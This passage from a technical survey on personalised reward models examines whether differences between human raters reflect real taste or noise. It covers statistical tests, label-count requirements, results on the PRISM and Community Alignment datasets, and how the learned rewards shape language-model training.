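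Deciding by a single feature may reflect taste rather than error. Fiebig and colleagues treat people who do this as consumers with extreme tastes, and count their model's ability to represent them as a success. A patient who considers only side effects may be avoiding effort, or may have had a terrible reaction to a drug. *Strong Preferences or Simplifying Heuristics* describes a survey that added two constructed choices to its twelve ordinary ones to check people's answers, then asked those who failed the checks about their choices. The study notes that there is no standard for how many failures make a person's data unacceptable.

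### What outside information could reveal

Separating u from v requires evidence about what the rater believes or would choose if she knew more. Developers could get some of this evidence from questions with known answers, by showing her a confident false answer and a hesitant true one and asking which she prefers and which is accurate. If she says the false answer is accurate, her preference may rest on a mistake. If she knows it is false and still prefers it, she probably has a taste for confidence. Her choices between such pairs on subjects she knows well could then show how much she values accuracy.

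Testing raters on questions with known answers works only when the responses being compared contain facts someone can check, which rules out most comparisons between poems. It also assumes that a rater's performance on the test questions carries over to other questions, but a rater who spots the wrong capital of Australia may still miss a dangerous drug dose.

Expertise helps where developers don't have known correct answers. A doctor can spot a wrong dose, but replacing the rater's label with the doctor's would also add the doctor's tastes, perhaps for technical language. It is safer to use only the expert's factual judgement and let the rater decide how much it matters. Even then, somebody has to decide who counts as an expert. Xu and Jurgens cite research in which members of a community labelled gang-related language differently from academic annotators. The relevant expertise there was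 lived experience, so choosing experts by academic credentials might have selected the wrong people.

The most direct method is to tell the rater about the error and ask her to judge again. A second group should judge again without new information, because people often change their choices anyway. If 32% of choices change without the correction, as in the small three-day experiment described earlier, and 50% change with it, only the 18-point difference is evidence that the correction mattered.

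Treating the later choice as the better one assumes that the correction informed the rater without steering her. *Guidance or Misdirection?* uses a health survey to test whether feedback makes people's choices more consistent or shifts their tastes. Hess and Rose's argument implies that choices alone can show whether feedback changed all the weights in proportion, but not whether a proportional change came from greater care or stronger feeling. A change in the ratio between weights is just as ambiguous, because a rater who starts to favour accurate answers after a correction may have cared about accuracy all along or may have worked out which answers the researchers wanted.

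## How can one test whether a fitted difference between raters is real?

Mixtures and personalised reward models produce rater types or rater vectors whether or not the raters differ. Six tests can help check whether a fitted difference is real.

### Removing the personal term

The simplest test is to remove the personal part of the model and measure how much worse it predicts held-out labels. Eldagla and colleagues do this by setting every rater's deviation from the population weights to zero after training. If predictions get worse, the deviations helped predict new labels. If they don't, the deviations are noise, or the data were too sparse to estimate them well.

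Deleting part of a trained model can exaggerate that part's value, because the rest of the model has learned to rely on it. Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, measured this with a model that categorises news articles using a history of each user's other articles. Hiding the history from the trained model lowered accuracy by 4.8 points, but training a model without histories from the start lowered it by only 2.3. A fair test therefore compares a model that fits differences between raters with a separately trained pooled model.

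Developers also need to choose the model's settings on different labels from those used to measure the gain. Zhang, Che and colleagues (2026) report in *RobotEQ 3.0* that questionnaire profiles improved predictions of which robot actions people prefer by up to 16.8 points. But they chose the best-scoring profile setting for each participant and model after seeing the scores, so part of the gain comes from that selection.

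### Using another rater's vector

A second test is to freeze the trained model, give each rater another rater's vector, and predict the held-out labels again. If the predictions are just as good, the vectors don't describe individuals. Eldagla and colleagues found that, for simulated raters with known tastes, a rater's own reward direction was 40 points more accurate than another rater's.

A drop in accuracy after swapping users' vectors is weaker evidence than it seems, because the wrong vector can lower accuracy even when the right one doesn't improve it. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Personalized Modality Weighting Actually Personalized?*, found an extreme case in video recommendation. One model gave each user personal weights on different kinds of information about a video, such as its tags and music. Swapping these weights between users lowered accuracy by 4.6 points, but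 even with the correct weights the model was 0.7 points less accurate than one that used the same weights for everybody. The model calculated the weights from the same user vector it used to predict which videos a person would like. When the researchers gave the weights a separate vector, the loss from swapping almost disappeared. They recommend always reporting the gain over a single shared setting alongside the loss from swapping.

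Swapping can also change the subject matter. In Romanova and colleagues' experiment, replacing a user's history with a random user's lowered accuracy by 10.1 points. Category labels without article text reproduced 86% of that drop, so most of it could reflect topics. When the researchers built replacement histories from other users' articles, matched for category and similar in wording, accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. Variational preference learning has the same weakness when a rater's context pairs all share a subject. The replacement vector should therefore come from someone who judged similar prompts.

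### Shuffling the raters and refitting

The third test measures how much "taste" a method finds when there is none. Simply renaming the raters before training achieves nothing, as Zheng and colleagues point out. If all of Anna's labels are now under Ben's name, the model learns Anna's vector and calls it Ben's. The shuffle has to break up each person's set of labels:

1. Keep every pair and its label, but reassign the raters' names at random, so that each name keeps the same number of labels.
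2. Refit the whole model, including any choice of settings, and record its gain over a pooled model on held-out labels.
3. Repeat this 199 times.

If the real gain is larger than all 199 shuffled gains, chance alone would produce a gain that large about once in 200 tries. If it falls among them, the method does no better on the real raters than on shuffled ones. The coin flippers whom hard clustering sorted into "long" and "short" groups would fail this test, because their apparent consistency of 69% on the training labels would be just as high after shuffling.

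Shuffling labels freely also breaks the link between raters and the subjects they judged, so a model could pass the test by learning about the subjects rather than the raters. Where several people judged the same pair, exchanging labels only among them avoids this problem.

Romanova and colleagues used a similar comparison to check whether personalisation mattered mainly to a small minority of users. A tenth of users accounted for 51% of the total effect of replacing histories, but with only about five test items per user, chance alone makes the effect look concentrated in a few people. The researchers tested this by giving each user test results drawn at random from all users' results. On a scale where 1 means that a single user accounts for the whole effect, concentration was 0.758 in the random data and 0.761 in the real data.

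### Comparing two halves of a rater's labels

The fourth test splits each rater's labels into two random halves, estimates a vector from each half, and correlates the two estimates across raters. Random errors in one half don't recur in the other, so the correlation should be close to zero if the vectors contain only noise. A clearly positive correlation means that the vectors capture something stable about the raters.

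How high the correlation can get depends on the number of labels. Suppose everyone in population III, where half the people choose A with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.5, judges the pair n times without remembering earlier choices. The expected correlation between the two half-averages is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+2\sigma^2/n},$$

where τ² = 0.04 is the between-person variance and σ² = 0.17 is the within-person variance. This gives 0.32 for four labels, 0.54 for ten and 0.85 for fifty, although the tastes are equally stable in all three cases. *Preference Is Not Intervention* (2026) allows for this when it measures whether documents help different readers in stable ways. It compares the correlation over 1,000 random splits with the correlation in artificial data that are just as sparse but have stable differences by construction.

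The correlation should use only the personal deviations, since preferences that everybody shares would make the two halves correlate anyway. Predicted rewards are also safer to compare than the vectors themselves. When Eldagla and colleagues fitted a population direction to each of two separate groups of raters, the directions had a cosine of only 0.37, but the resulting scores for new pairs had a correlation of 0.92. The two halves should come from different days if possible, or a passing mood could be mistaken for a lasting taste.

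### Planting a known taste

A method may find no differences between raters because it cannot detect them. To check this, researchers add a known difference in taste to the data and see whether the method finds it. Eldagla and colleagues took the embeddings of real answers in PRISM, divided the users into two groups, and altered the embeddings so that the groups had opposite tastes along one direction. With 15 pairs per user, their model's accuracy was 54% without the added difference and 83% with it. The model's failure to find natural differences is therefore informative, because the model can detect a difference like the one they added.

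Passing shows only that the method can find tastes like the planted one. Accuracy was the same when the taste was eight times as strong, so the experiment doesn't show how weak a taste could be before the method missed it. Zheng and colleagues planted preferences at four strengths and measured how well the learned weights revealed each user's planted preference, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score rose with preference strength, from 0.57 to 0.89 in one dataset and from 0.64 to 1.00 in another. These results don't fully support their conclusion that personal weights didn't help on the real data because there was no signal to find. Recovery was close to chance at the weakest strength in the first dataset, and the planted preferences had exactly the form the models assumed. Eldagla and colleagues accept that their method could have missed weaker tastes or tastes of another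 form.

### Holding out whole prompts

The sixth test splits the data by prompt, so that no prompt appears in both the training data and the test data. If a model's advantage disappears, it probably came from remembering which answers had won. An advantage that remains may still depend on a shortcut that works across prompts.

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked for such shortcuts. They trained a pooled reward model on 25 random subsets of each dataset and compared its predictions for each pair with and without that pair in the training data. In PRISM, where 21 language models wrote the answers, nothing they measured influenced the predictions more than which language model wrote each answer. In Community Alignment, a preference dataset from five countries, the reward models did much worse on unseen labels from people with no more than a secondary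 education. Nearly all of these people joined in a second recruitment wave, so a fitted difference between them and other raters might come from how that wave was run. Holding out all the answers from one language model, or comparing raters only within a recruitment wave, would help rule out these explanations.

| Test | Can it rule out random noise? | Can it rule out data artefacts? |
|---|---|---|
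| Remove the personal term | Yes, on held-out labels | No |
| Use another rater's vector | Yes, on held-out labels | Only if both raters judged similar material |
| Shuffle raters and refit | Yes | Subject differences, if labels move only within a pair |
| Compare two halves | Yes | Passing moods, if the halves come from different days |
| Plant a known taste | No, but it shows what the method can find | No |
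| Hold out whole prompts | Yes, if the other tests use this split | Memorised answers, but not shortcuts that recur |

None of these tests detects stable error, which recurs on new prompts and in both halves of a rater's labels.

### The ceiling on prediction

If a rater chooses A with probability p, no model can predict her choice correctly more often than the larger of p and 1 − p. Recommender-system researchers call this kind of limit the "magic barrier". *The Magic Barrier Revisited* (Jasberg and Sizov, 2017) extends the theory behind it.

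Asking people to judge the same pairs again helps to locate the ceiling, but the rate at which they agree with themselves is not the ceiling itself. A rater who chooses A 80% of the time agrees with herself in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of repeats, yet a model that always predicts A is right 80% of the time. Another rater might be certain about 36% of pairs and flip a coin on the rest. She also agrees with herself 68% of the time, but nobody can predict more than 68% of her choices. In general, if raters repeat a two-way choice at rate a, the ceiling lies between

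$$a \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}.$$

In the small three-day experiment in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, raters repeated 74% of their strong preferences, which puts the ceiling on a reward model's accuracy between 74% and 85%. The paper's reward model predicted 72.8% of strong preferences correctly, so it could be anywhere from about 1 to 12 points below the ceiling. With only 46 repeats, the 74% is uncertain by about 13 points either way.

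*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a quicker check. Participants talked to four language models, then both rated and ranked them, and the two methods gave the same favourite 68.8% of the time. Participants made both judgements in one sitting, so remembering the first may have raised this figure.

Preferences averaged over many people can be almost perfectly reproducible even if each person chooses almost at random. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark for advertising in chatbot answers, splits its labels into random halves and finds that the overall preferences in the two halves have a reliability of about 0.97. The paper warns that this figure isn't a ceiling on human performance.

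Accuracy above the ceiling set by raters' self-consistency is a sign of a data artefact. LoRe's held-out accuracy was about 98% with the formatting bug that Eldagla and colleagues found. Accuracy that high would require raters to agree with themselves at least 96% of the time. The bug added brackets and quotation marks to the rejected answers, so the model could recognise them without learning any preferences. Without the bug, accuracy was about 59%.

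### Why accuracy can miss real tastes

In population III, a pooled model that always predicts A is right 70% of the time. For a model given each rater's probability, predicting B would never improve accuracy either. This model is right 90% of the time for the first half of the population and 50% for the second, so its average is also 70%.

The average log loss, the penalty used in training, does reveal the difference:

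$$\begin{aligned}
\text{rater unknown:}\quad & -0.7\ln 0.7-0.3\ln 0.3 = 0.611\\
\text{rater known:}\quad & \tfrac12(0.325)+\tfrac12(0.693)=0.509
\end{aligned}$$

The average penalty is 0.325 for raters at 0.9 and 0.693 for raters at 0.5. The average squared error also falls, from 0.21 to 0.17, and this drop of 0.04 equals the between-person variance.

Barreto and colleagues give the general rule for accuracy. If p varies across raters, the best accuracy with and without knowing the rater satisfies

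$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(p,1-p)\big]\;\ge\;\max\big(\mathbb{E}[p],\,1-\mathbb{E}[p]\big).$$

The left side is larger only if some raters lean towards the answer that the population as a whole rejects. Accuracy therefore can't detect differences in how strongly raters lean the same way, so a null result in accuracy doesn't show that tastes are alike.

Log loss has weaknesses too. It penalizes overconfidence heavily. If a personal model predicts 99% for a rater who chooses A 90% of the time, its average penalty is 0.47, which is worse than the 0.44 for a pooled prediction of 70%. Rescaling the predictions on separate validation labels reduces this problem. A personal model can also improve log loss when raters differ only in consistency, and the second half of population III could simply be careless. To check, researchers can add a third model with one shared reward function and a separate scale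 for each rater. If it predicts as well as the full personal model, the labels give no evidence of different tastes.

A convincing study would report log loss and accuracy for all three models on held-out prompts. It would also report accuracy on only the pairs where the personal and pooled models predict different winners, since only these pairs can make the two models' overall accuracy differ. It would include how often raters agree with themselves and the weakest planted taste the method could detect, so that readers could interpret a null result.

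### How much data the tests need

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, calculates how many labels it takes to show that one language model is preferred to another. If people choose it with probability ½ + δ, a 90% chance of a statistically significant result requires about

$$n \approx \frac{2.63}{\delta^2}$$

labels. The same formula applies to a single rater. Showing that someone who picks the longer answer 60% of the time really leans that way takes about 263 labels, and about 16 if she picks it 90% of the time.

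Showing that raters differ at all takes far fewer labels from each person, because evidence adds up across people. Suppose half the raters prefer long answers and half prefer short ones. The test checks whether a rater's labels favour the same length more often than expected by chance. The table shows roughly how many raters are needed for a 90% chance of detecting the two groups.

| Labels per rater | Camps follow their taste 60% of the time | Camps follow their taste 70% of the time |
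|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6,600 raters | 410 raters |
| 5 | 710 raters | 53 raters |
| 10 | 180 raters | 16 raters |

When each rater gives two labels, halving the lean from 20 points to 10 multiplies the number of raters needed by 16. At the 10-point lean (60%), collecting ten labels per rater instead of two cuts the total needed from about 13,000 labels to 1,800. These figures are a best case because the test is designed for a taste already known to concern length, while a reward model has to find the relevant features first.

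Labels from the same person resemble one another, so error bars that treat them as independent are usually too narrow. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) finds that reaching significance takes more ratings once the analysis accounts for each rater's behaviour across items. On one measure for DICES, a dataset of safety ratings, the ideal number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100.

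Small gains in accuracy are hard to detect. Suppose a personal and a pooled model predict different winners on 10% of test pairs, and the personal model is one percentage point more accurate overall. Even if the labels are independent, one would need about 10,500 of them to have a 90% chance of detecting this gain. With 2,000, the chance is only about 29%. Lee concludes that comparisons between language models are often inconclusive because there is too little data, rather than because the models are equally good. The same caution applies to comparisons between personal and pooled reward models.

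## Do these models find individual tastes in real human data?

Most of the successes in earlier sections involve simulated raters. A simulated rater can supply thousands of labels, and researchers can check the model against the taste they gave the rater. Older human datasets were little help. HH-RLHF, for example, contains about 169,000 comparisons by 115 people but doesn't record who made each one (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*).

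### PRISM and Community Alignment

Two public datasets now link large numbers of labels to the people who gave them. In PRISM, which dates from late 2023, participants wrote their own opening messages, up to four language models answered each one, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. Any two answers with different ratings give a preference label. For Community Alignment, Zhang, Milli and colleagues had people choose the best of four answers. Raters wrote some of the prompts themselves, and other prompts went to many raters. To make the answers differ, the researchers told a language model to write several at once that represented diverse values.

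The table compares them with the two-rater simulation that Poddar and colleagues used to test variational preference learning (VPL).

| | Two-rater simulation | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 2 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Countries | – | 75 | 5 |
| Labels per rater | About 4,000 pairs | 19 comparisons (median) | 67 comparisons (median) |
| Raters per prompt | 2 | 1 | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts |
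| True tastes known | Yes | No | No |

When a rater picks the best of four answers, that choice can supply three pairs, each matching the chosen answer with one it beat. A typical PRISM rater still supplies only a few dozen pairs, and no one else judged the same ones.

### Reward Basis Decomposition

The most direct test on both datasets is Reward Basis Decomposition, which Eldagla and colleagues published in November 2026. It is the version of LoRe described earlier that allows negative weights. It splits each rater's weights into a population term and a personal deviation.

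For Community Alignment, the researchers used 200 raters who each had at least 50 pairs in English, with a median of 225. They computed embeddings with the Skywork reward model and held out 20% of the conversation turns for testing. Skywork's own scores predicted 64% of the held-out choices, and Reward Basis Decomposition predicted 67%. All of that gain came from the population term. Setting every personal deviation to zero changed accuracy by −0.07 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.19 across runs.

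Completely removing the penalty on deviations didn't help, so an overly strong penalty may not explain the result. But training still stopped when the validation score levelled off, which can hold deviations back even without a penalty. The researchers also found no gain among the 141 raters with at least 200 pairs, or among the 37 with at least 250, which is some evidence against the explanation that most raters gave too few labels.

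They also trained the shared parts on 140 raters and fitted only a deviation for each of the other 60. The table gives the percentage of these new raters' choices that the model predicted correctly.

| Pairs from each new rater | Population term only | With a personal term | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6 | 65.4 | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 66.6 | 65.5 | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 66.6 | 66.3 | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
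| 50 | 66.6 | 66.1 | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

The PRISM results were similar. With 1,029 raters, the population term raised accuracy from 59.0% to 63.3%, but a rater's own reward direction predicted that rater's held-out choices no better than a randomly chosen rater's direction did.

The method finds individual tastes planted in the data. On the synthetic dataset with 60 raters, a single shared direction predicted 52% of choices, while each rater's own direction predicted 91%. With the opposing tastes planted in PRISM's embeddings, the shared direction predicted 57% and personal directions predicted 88%.

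In both cases the planted tastes were weighted sums of the embedding's own numbers, so these results don't show whether Skywork's embedding captures how people's tastes really differ.

### The formatting bug in LoRe

The large gains that Bose and colleagues reported for LoRe on PRISM do not contradict these null results, because they came from the formatting bug mentioned earlier. Eldagla and colleagues traced the bug to the released code, which stored each chosen answer as plain text but each rejected answer as a list, so the rejected answers appeared with brackets and quotation marks around them. Testing on held-out data did not reveal the bug because the test pairs had the same flaw.

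The preprocessing bug made every direction in the shared basis converge on the one that detected the punctuation. Correcting it lowered held-out accuracy from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the underlying reward model. Eldagla and colleagues also found that LoRe's reference direction, which was supposed to be the reward model's scoring weights, was a column from an unrelated internal layer. They report that the LoRe team confirmed in correspondence that the preprocessing had affected its published figures.

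### How much the null result rules out

Eldagla and colleagues used a single set of embeddings and a linear reward, so they could have missed tastes that depend on the prompt in complicated ways. They also left out the non-English comparisons in Community Alignment, which make up about two-thirds of the dataset, and this probably removed much of the cultural variety.

The experiment measured prediction only by accuracy, which misses differences in how strongly people hold the same preference. Accuracy is also imprecise for individuals, because the median PRISM rater had 15 held-out pairs, which gives a margin of error of about 24 percentage points. The experiment can detect an average benefit, but it can't show whether a few people benefited a lot.

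Small average gains could also go undetected. If the personal and population models predict different winners on 10% of pairs, as in the earlier example, the 9,010 held-out pairs from Community Alignment give at best an 85% chance of detecting a one-point gain. The chance of detecting a half-point gain is about a third.

### Stable differences that barely improve prediction

PRISM does show individual differences when measured more finely. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) described each answer by twelve interpretable features, such as length, use of lists and refusal phrases, and compared the ratings one person gave to different answers to the same prompt. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others received about 5.6 more points out of 100. People showed stable differences in how much weight they gave several features, especially length.

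The comments that participants could leave after each conversation support this. The researchers searched them for requests for shorter or longer answers, and found that people who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings. The link held when the researchers used only comments from earlier conversations, so the comments were not just reactions to the answers being rated. This is better evidence of taste than a fitted rater vector because comments and ratings both show the same preference.

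But these differences barely helped predict choices. The largest gain in held-out accuracy from any personal information Chen and colleagues tried was 0.13 percentage points, compared with 1.11 from a better pooled model.

This is partly because the differences between people were small. Each standard deviation increase in requests for brevity lowered the weight on length by about 0.8 points, from an average of 5.6, so most people who asked for shorter answers still tended to rate longer ones higher. If we extend the fitted line, even somebody who asked for brevity in half of their conversations would be roughly indifferent to length. A personal model would therefore seldom predict a different winner for people who asked for brevity. It also couldn't estimate their weights well from a median of six conversations per person.

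*PRISM-X*, by Kirk and colleagues, followed up with 530 of the original participants two years later. Chen and colleagues report that training on one person's own preferences gave only marginal gains over training on pooled preferences.

### SynthesizeMe and the choice of training data

*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) reports a more favourable result. Its method uses a language model to generate possible reasons for some of a rater's choices, and keeps the reasons that best predict the rater's other choices. The language model then writes a short persona based on those reasons. The persona and a few example choices go into the prompt of the model that judges new pairs.

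The researchers tested it on PersonalRewardBench, a benchmark they built from about 720 PRISM participants and 131 users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous chatbots. The table shows the percentage of choices each method predicted correctly with Llama 3.1 8B. GPO predicts preferences from embeddings of earlier choices, and PAL treats each rater as a blend of a few prototypes.

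| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained judge, no personal information | 53.7 | 52.8 |
| Untrained judge with persona and examples | 61.6 | 55.2 |
| GPO | 56.7 | 56.5 |
| PAL | 56.7 | 54.2 |
| VPL | 54.9 | 58.2 |
| Pooled reward model | 68.3 | 64.3 |
| Pooled reward model with persona and examples | 69.7 | 62.7 |

The pooled reward model beat VPL by 13 points on Chatbot Arena and 6 on PRISM, but it trained on far more data. It used the unfiltered datasets, which have about 23,000 and 44,000 pairs, while the personalised methods could train on only part of the filtered benchmark, which has 1,338 and 16,705 pairs in all. The pooled model's training data also included the test users' own earlier choices. The comparison therefore shows that pooling a lot of data worked better than personalising with little data. It does not show that VPL would lose on equal terms.

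Adding personas and examples to the pooled model is a fairer test. Across three model sizes and both datasets, this changed accuracy by −2.5 to +1.4 points, and every change was within the margin of error.

The gains for untrained judges are larger, and some are statistically clear. On PRISM, Llama 3.3 70B improved from 54.4% to 57.8% when it was given examples of the user's choices, give or take about 1.2 points on each figure. But the model had not been trained on these datasets, so the examples may have taught it what people in general choose. Testing it with another user's examples would separate that effect from learning the user's own tastes.

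In a related check, Ryan and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini whether a persona matched what a PRISM participant had said they wanted from AI. Personas written by the 70B model were judged a match 56% of the time for the right person and about 46% of the time for a random one. The personas therefore contain some information about the individual, though part of it may be the subjects that person likes to discuss.

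The benchmark's filters also affect the scores. The researchers kept prompts that GPT-4o-mini rated as suitable for personalisation, and pairs on which five language-model judges disagreed. The aim was to select pairs where taste matters, but judges also disagree when two answers are about equally good, and a person's choice between those may be close to random. Selecting for disagreement also pushes an untrained judge's score towards 50%, which leaves more room for improvement.

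Other studies use different subsets of PRISM. *P-GenRM* (2026) uses the PRISM part of PersonalRewardBench, which drops pairs with close ratings. *PEARL* (2026) keeps only sets of four answers whose ratings span more than 30% of the scale, a filter that leaves 18.5% of the interactions. Dropping near-ties removes many noisy labels, so accuracies from different papers are not comparable even when they all use PRISM.

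### Test-time training

The largest recent gains come from a method that hasn't been shown to work on human labels. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) adapt a reward model to each rater by changing some of its weights while it runs. Write k(y) for the network's internal summary of answer y. For each of the rater's past choices, the method takes the summary of the chosen answer, k⁺, and subtracts that of the rejected one, k⁻. In a single layer, the reward of a new answer then changes by

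$$\Delta r(y)=c\sum_i\big(k_i^{+}-k_i^{-}\big)\cdot k(y),$$

where c is the same for every rater. An answer gains reward if it resembles those the rater chose, and loses reward if it resembles those they rejected. The sum is a personal weight vector, which the method obtains by adding up differences instead of fitting a regression.

With four past choices per rater and a small Qwen model, accuracy on two-type UltraFeedback data was 75.4%, compared with 49.9% for a pooled model and 50.2% for VPL. On PersonalLLM it was 61.3%, compared with 48.8% for the pooled model. All three benchmarks in the paper use simulated raters with fixed rules. As in the original VPL test, a pooled score near 50% suggests that the two-type raters disagreed on nearly every test pair. This is far from the case in PRISM.

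The paper's diagnostic test is more relevant to human data. Wang and colleagues trained ordinary reward models that receive a rater's past choices as text, then swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in that text. The swap implied the opposite preference on the new pair, yet 86% of the previously correct predictions stayed the same. On the two-type task, including past choices raised training accuracy from 48% to 97%, but test accuracy was only 53%. The models had apparently used the content of the examples but not the labels showing which answers the rater chose.

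These models had 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to the much larger judges in SynthesizeMe. Repeating the swap on PRISM would show whether those judges respond to a person's choices or only to the subjects of those choices.

### Inconsistent ratings and absent preferences

A personal model can't find a taste that the rater doesn't have. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that some labels reflect no preference at all, so they are neither taste nor error. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

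The researchers looked for cases where one person had rated nearly identical material more than once. They found 683 such pairs in PRISM, and in 20% of them the two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In PluriHarms, the dataset of harm ratings, 36% of 673 more loosely matched pairs differed by that much. One participant gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version of it.

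They then examined 44 PRISM cases in which the prompt and answer were identical but the scores differed by 15 points or more. They attributed 25 of these (57%) to non-attitudes, as when one participant scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. They classed another 14 as preferences constructed on the spot, as when someone scored a neutral answer about Kanye West at 87 and then 54. Because these cases were selected for being inconsistent, the 57% doesn't estimate how many PRISM labels lack a preference.

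The evidence that raters had no preference in those 25 cases is also indirect. The researchers reasoned from the content that a greeting gives little basis for an opinion. But PRISM participants rated several answers side by side, so the same greeting might deserve 100 next to three poor replies and 50 next to three better ones. Scores can also move without changing which answer wins, and reward models trained on pairs use only which answer won. When 20 per cent of scores move by 15 points, the share of choices that reverse could therefore be lower or higher than 20 per cent.

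Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the less consistent half of raters in PluriHarms gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average, and that removing the inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The scale may partly explain these results. Someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so consistent raters will tend to be those who see the most harm. Filtering by consistency would then remove people with a more permissive standard, which may be a taste rather than an error.

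People may also prefer some answers to others but have no preference between the two they are shown. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to mark each of three answers as acceptable or not, with three people judging each prompt. On 79% of the 107 prompts, at least two answers won majority approval. Participants accepted 65% of all answers, and independent approval at that rate would give about 80%, so the 79% does not by itself show hidden agreement. It does show that people often accept more than one answer. A forced choice between two acceptable answers may record very little, although someone can find both acceptable and still prefer one.

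### Why is the personal signal so weak?

One explanation is that people want similar things, as they surely do on many pairs of responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) gives an example from PRISM in which a participant asked who the president of South Africa was. One model named Jacob Zuma, who had left office years before, and the other named Cyril Ramaphosa, so a reward model can predict the choice without a rater vector.

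People's descriptions of what they want from an AI suggest that their tastes are not all the same. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, coded the instructions that all 1,500 PRISM participants wrote for an ideal AI. Nearly half (49%) asked for truthfulness, the only value that more than a quarter requested. About 9% wanted the AI to seem human and 5% wanted the opposite. Participants also disagreed about guardrails on what an AI will say. But most mentioned neither subject, and a dislike of human-like chatbots affects a label only if one of the two answers is more human-like.

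Zhang, Milli and colleagues found wider differences in a separate survey of 15,000 people, who chose among answers written to express opposing values, such as traditional and secular ones. Some of that spread must be chance, because each person saw only about 14 prompts, roughly seven on each of two dimensions of values. If a traditional answer scores 0, a balanced one 0.5 and a secular one 1, the average scores of people choosing at random on seven prompts would have a standard deviation of about 0.15.

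The answers in a dataset may also be too alike to reveal such differences. The same researchers kept PRISM's prompts but had GPT-4o choose the winners according to one fixed value, such as tradition. Language models trained on PRISM's original answers barely moved towards that value. When the answers came from a prompt asking for diverse values, in most cases the trained models beat their original versions 70–90% of the time. This limits what the planted-taste result on PRISM shows, because Eldagla and colleagues altered the embeddings so that the answers differed along the planted direction. PRISM's real answers may differ too little in how traditional they are for a taste for tradition to affect which one a rater prefers. But Community Alignment uses diverse answers, and personal terms didn't help there either, at least among raters working in English.

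Noisy labels weaken every estimate, including the shared ones. The population term still improved on Skywork by three or four points in both datasets, so the labels are far from pure noise. That term averages over the noise of hundreds of raters, while a personal term averages over the noise of only one. Noise therefore matters mainly because each person has given too few labels to average it out.

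A rough calculation shows how easily a real taste could go undetected in this way. Suppose each choice depends on the sum of shared preferences, personal taste and noise, all normally distributed, and shared preferences alone predict 67% of choices. If personal taste accounts for 5% of the total variance, a model with perfect estimates of everyone's taste would reach 68.8%. A model whose estimates captured only 30% of that variance would reach 67.5%, and the Community Alignment test would probably miss that half-point gain.

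Studies with more labels per person give this some support. Park and colleagues found clear differences among five workers who had each given more than 5,000 labels. Bai and colleagues studied choices between images and gained about eight points from personal weights and a population term for users with only 31 to 60 labels, so the number of labels needed depends heavily on the material. However, these users wrote their own prompts, so some of the gain may reflect the subjects they chose.

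The hardest explanation to rule out is still that the features are unsuitable. Skywork learned its embedding from pooled preferences, and Barreto and colleagues found in simulation that features learned without rater identities miss what separates people. In a study of human participants by Chen and colleagues, people said before chatting how important seven qualities were to them, such as factual accuracy and creativity. These priorities didn't predict how people responded to simple text measures of the same qualities, such as the number of figures and names as a measure of factual accuracy, but they did predict higher ratings for language models that *other* participants considered strong on that quality. When the researchers matched each priority with the wrong quality, the link disappeared. So a stated taste can appear present or absent depending on how the answers are measured.

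On this evidence, a pooled model does well on most pairs because raters have similar tastes, and the remaining differences are hard to use because labels are scarce. It is still unclear whether better features would recover much more. Personal terms in Skywork's embedding did not improve predictions for raters with several hundred labels, and more data of the same kind may not change that. Fitting the shared features on Community Alignment, with rater identities included, would test whether better features help. Asking some of the same people to judge the dataset's 2,582 shared prompts again would show how much of their disagreement is stable.

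## What happens when a language model is trained on the estimated tastes?

A reward model affects users only through the language model that developers train on it. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the ideal result of that training:

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\kappa\, r(x,y)}.$$

Here π₀ is the starting model, π is the trained one, and κ sets how strongly training follows the reward. If answer A scores 0.2 higher than B, training multiplies the odds of A over B by 1.2 when κ is 1, and by 55 when κ is 20. Counting a few careless labels as taste may shift a reward only slightly, but when κ is large, that shift can decide nearly every answer the model gives.

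### A separate model for each type

EM-DPO, the mixture method of Chidambaram and colleagues, trains one language model per rater type, so a mistake about one type mainly affects that type's model. If the raters in a type choose at random, their estimated rewards are nearly flat, and their model stays close to the starting one. If they believe confident falsehoods, their model produces more such falsehoods. If the method treats a real taste as error, people with that taste get a model trained for other people's tastes.

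### One model for everybody

Many developers want a single model, so they have to choose how to combine the types. The simplest choice is to maximise the average reward, which developers can't always identify from anonymous labels. Each type then counts in proportion to its share of raters and the size of its reward differences, so a type with few raters can lose on every question.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, protect small types by maximising the reward of whichever type is worst off:

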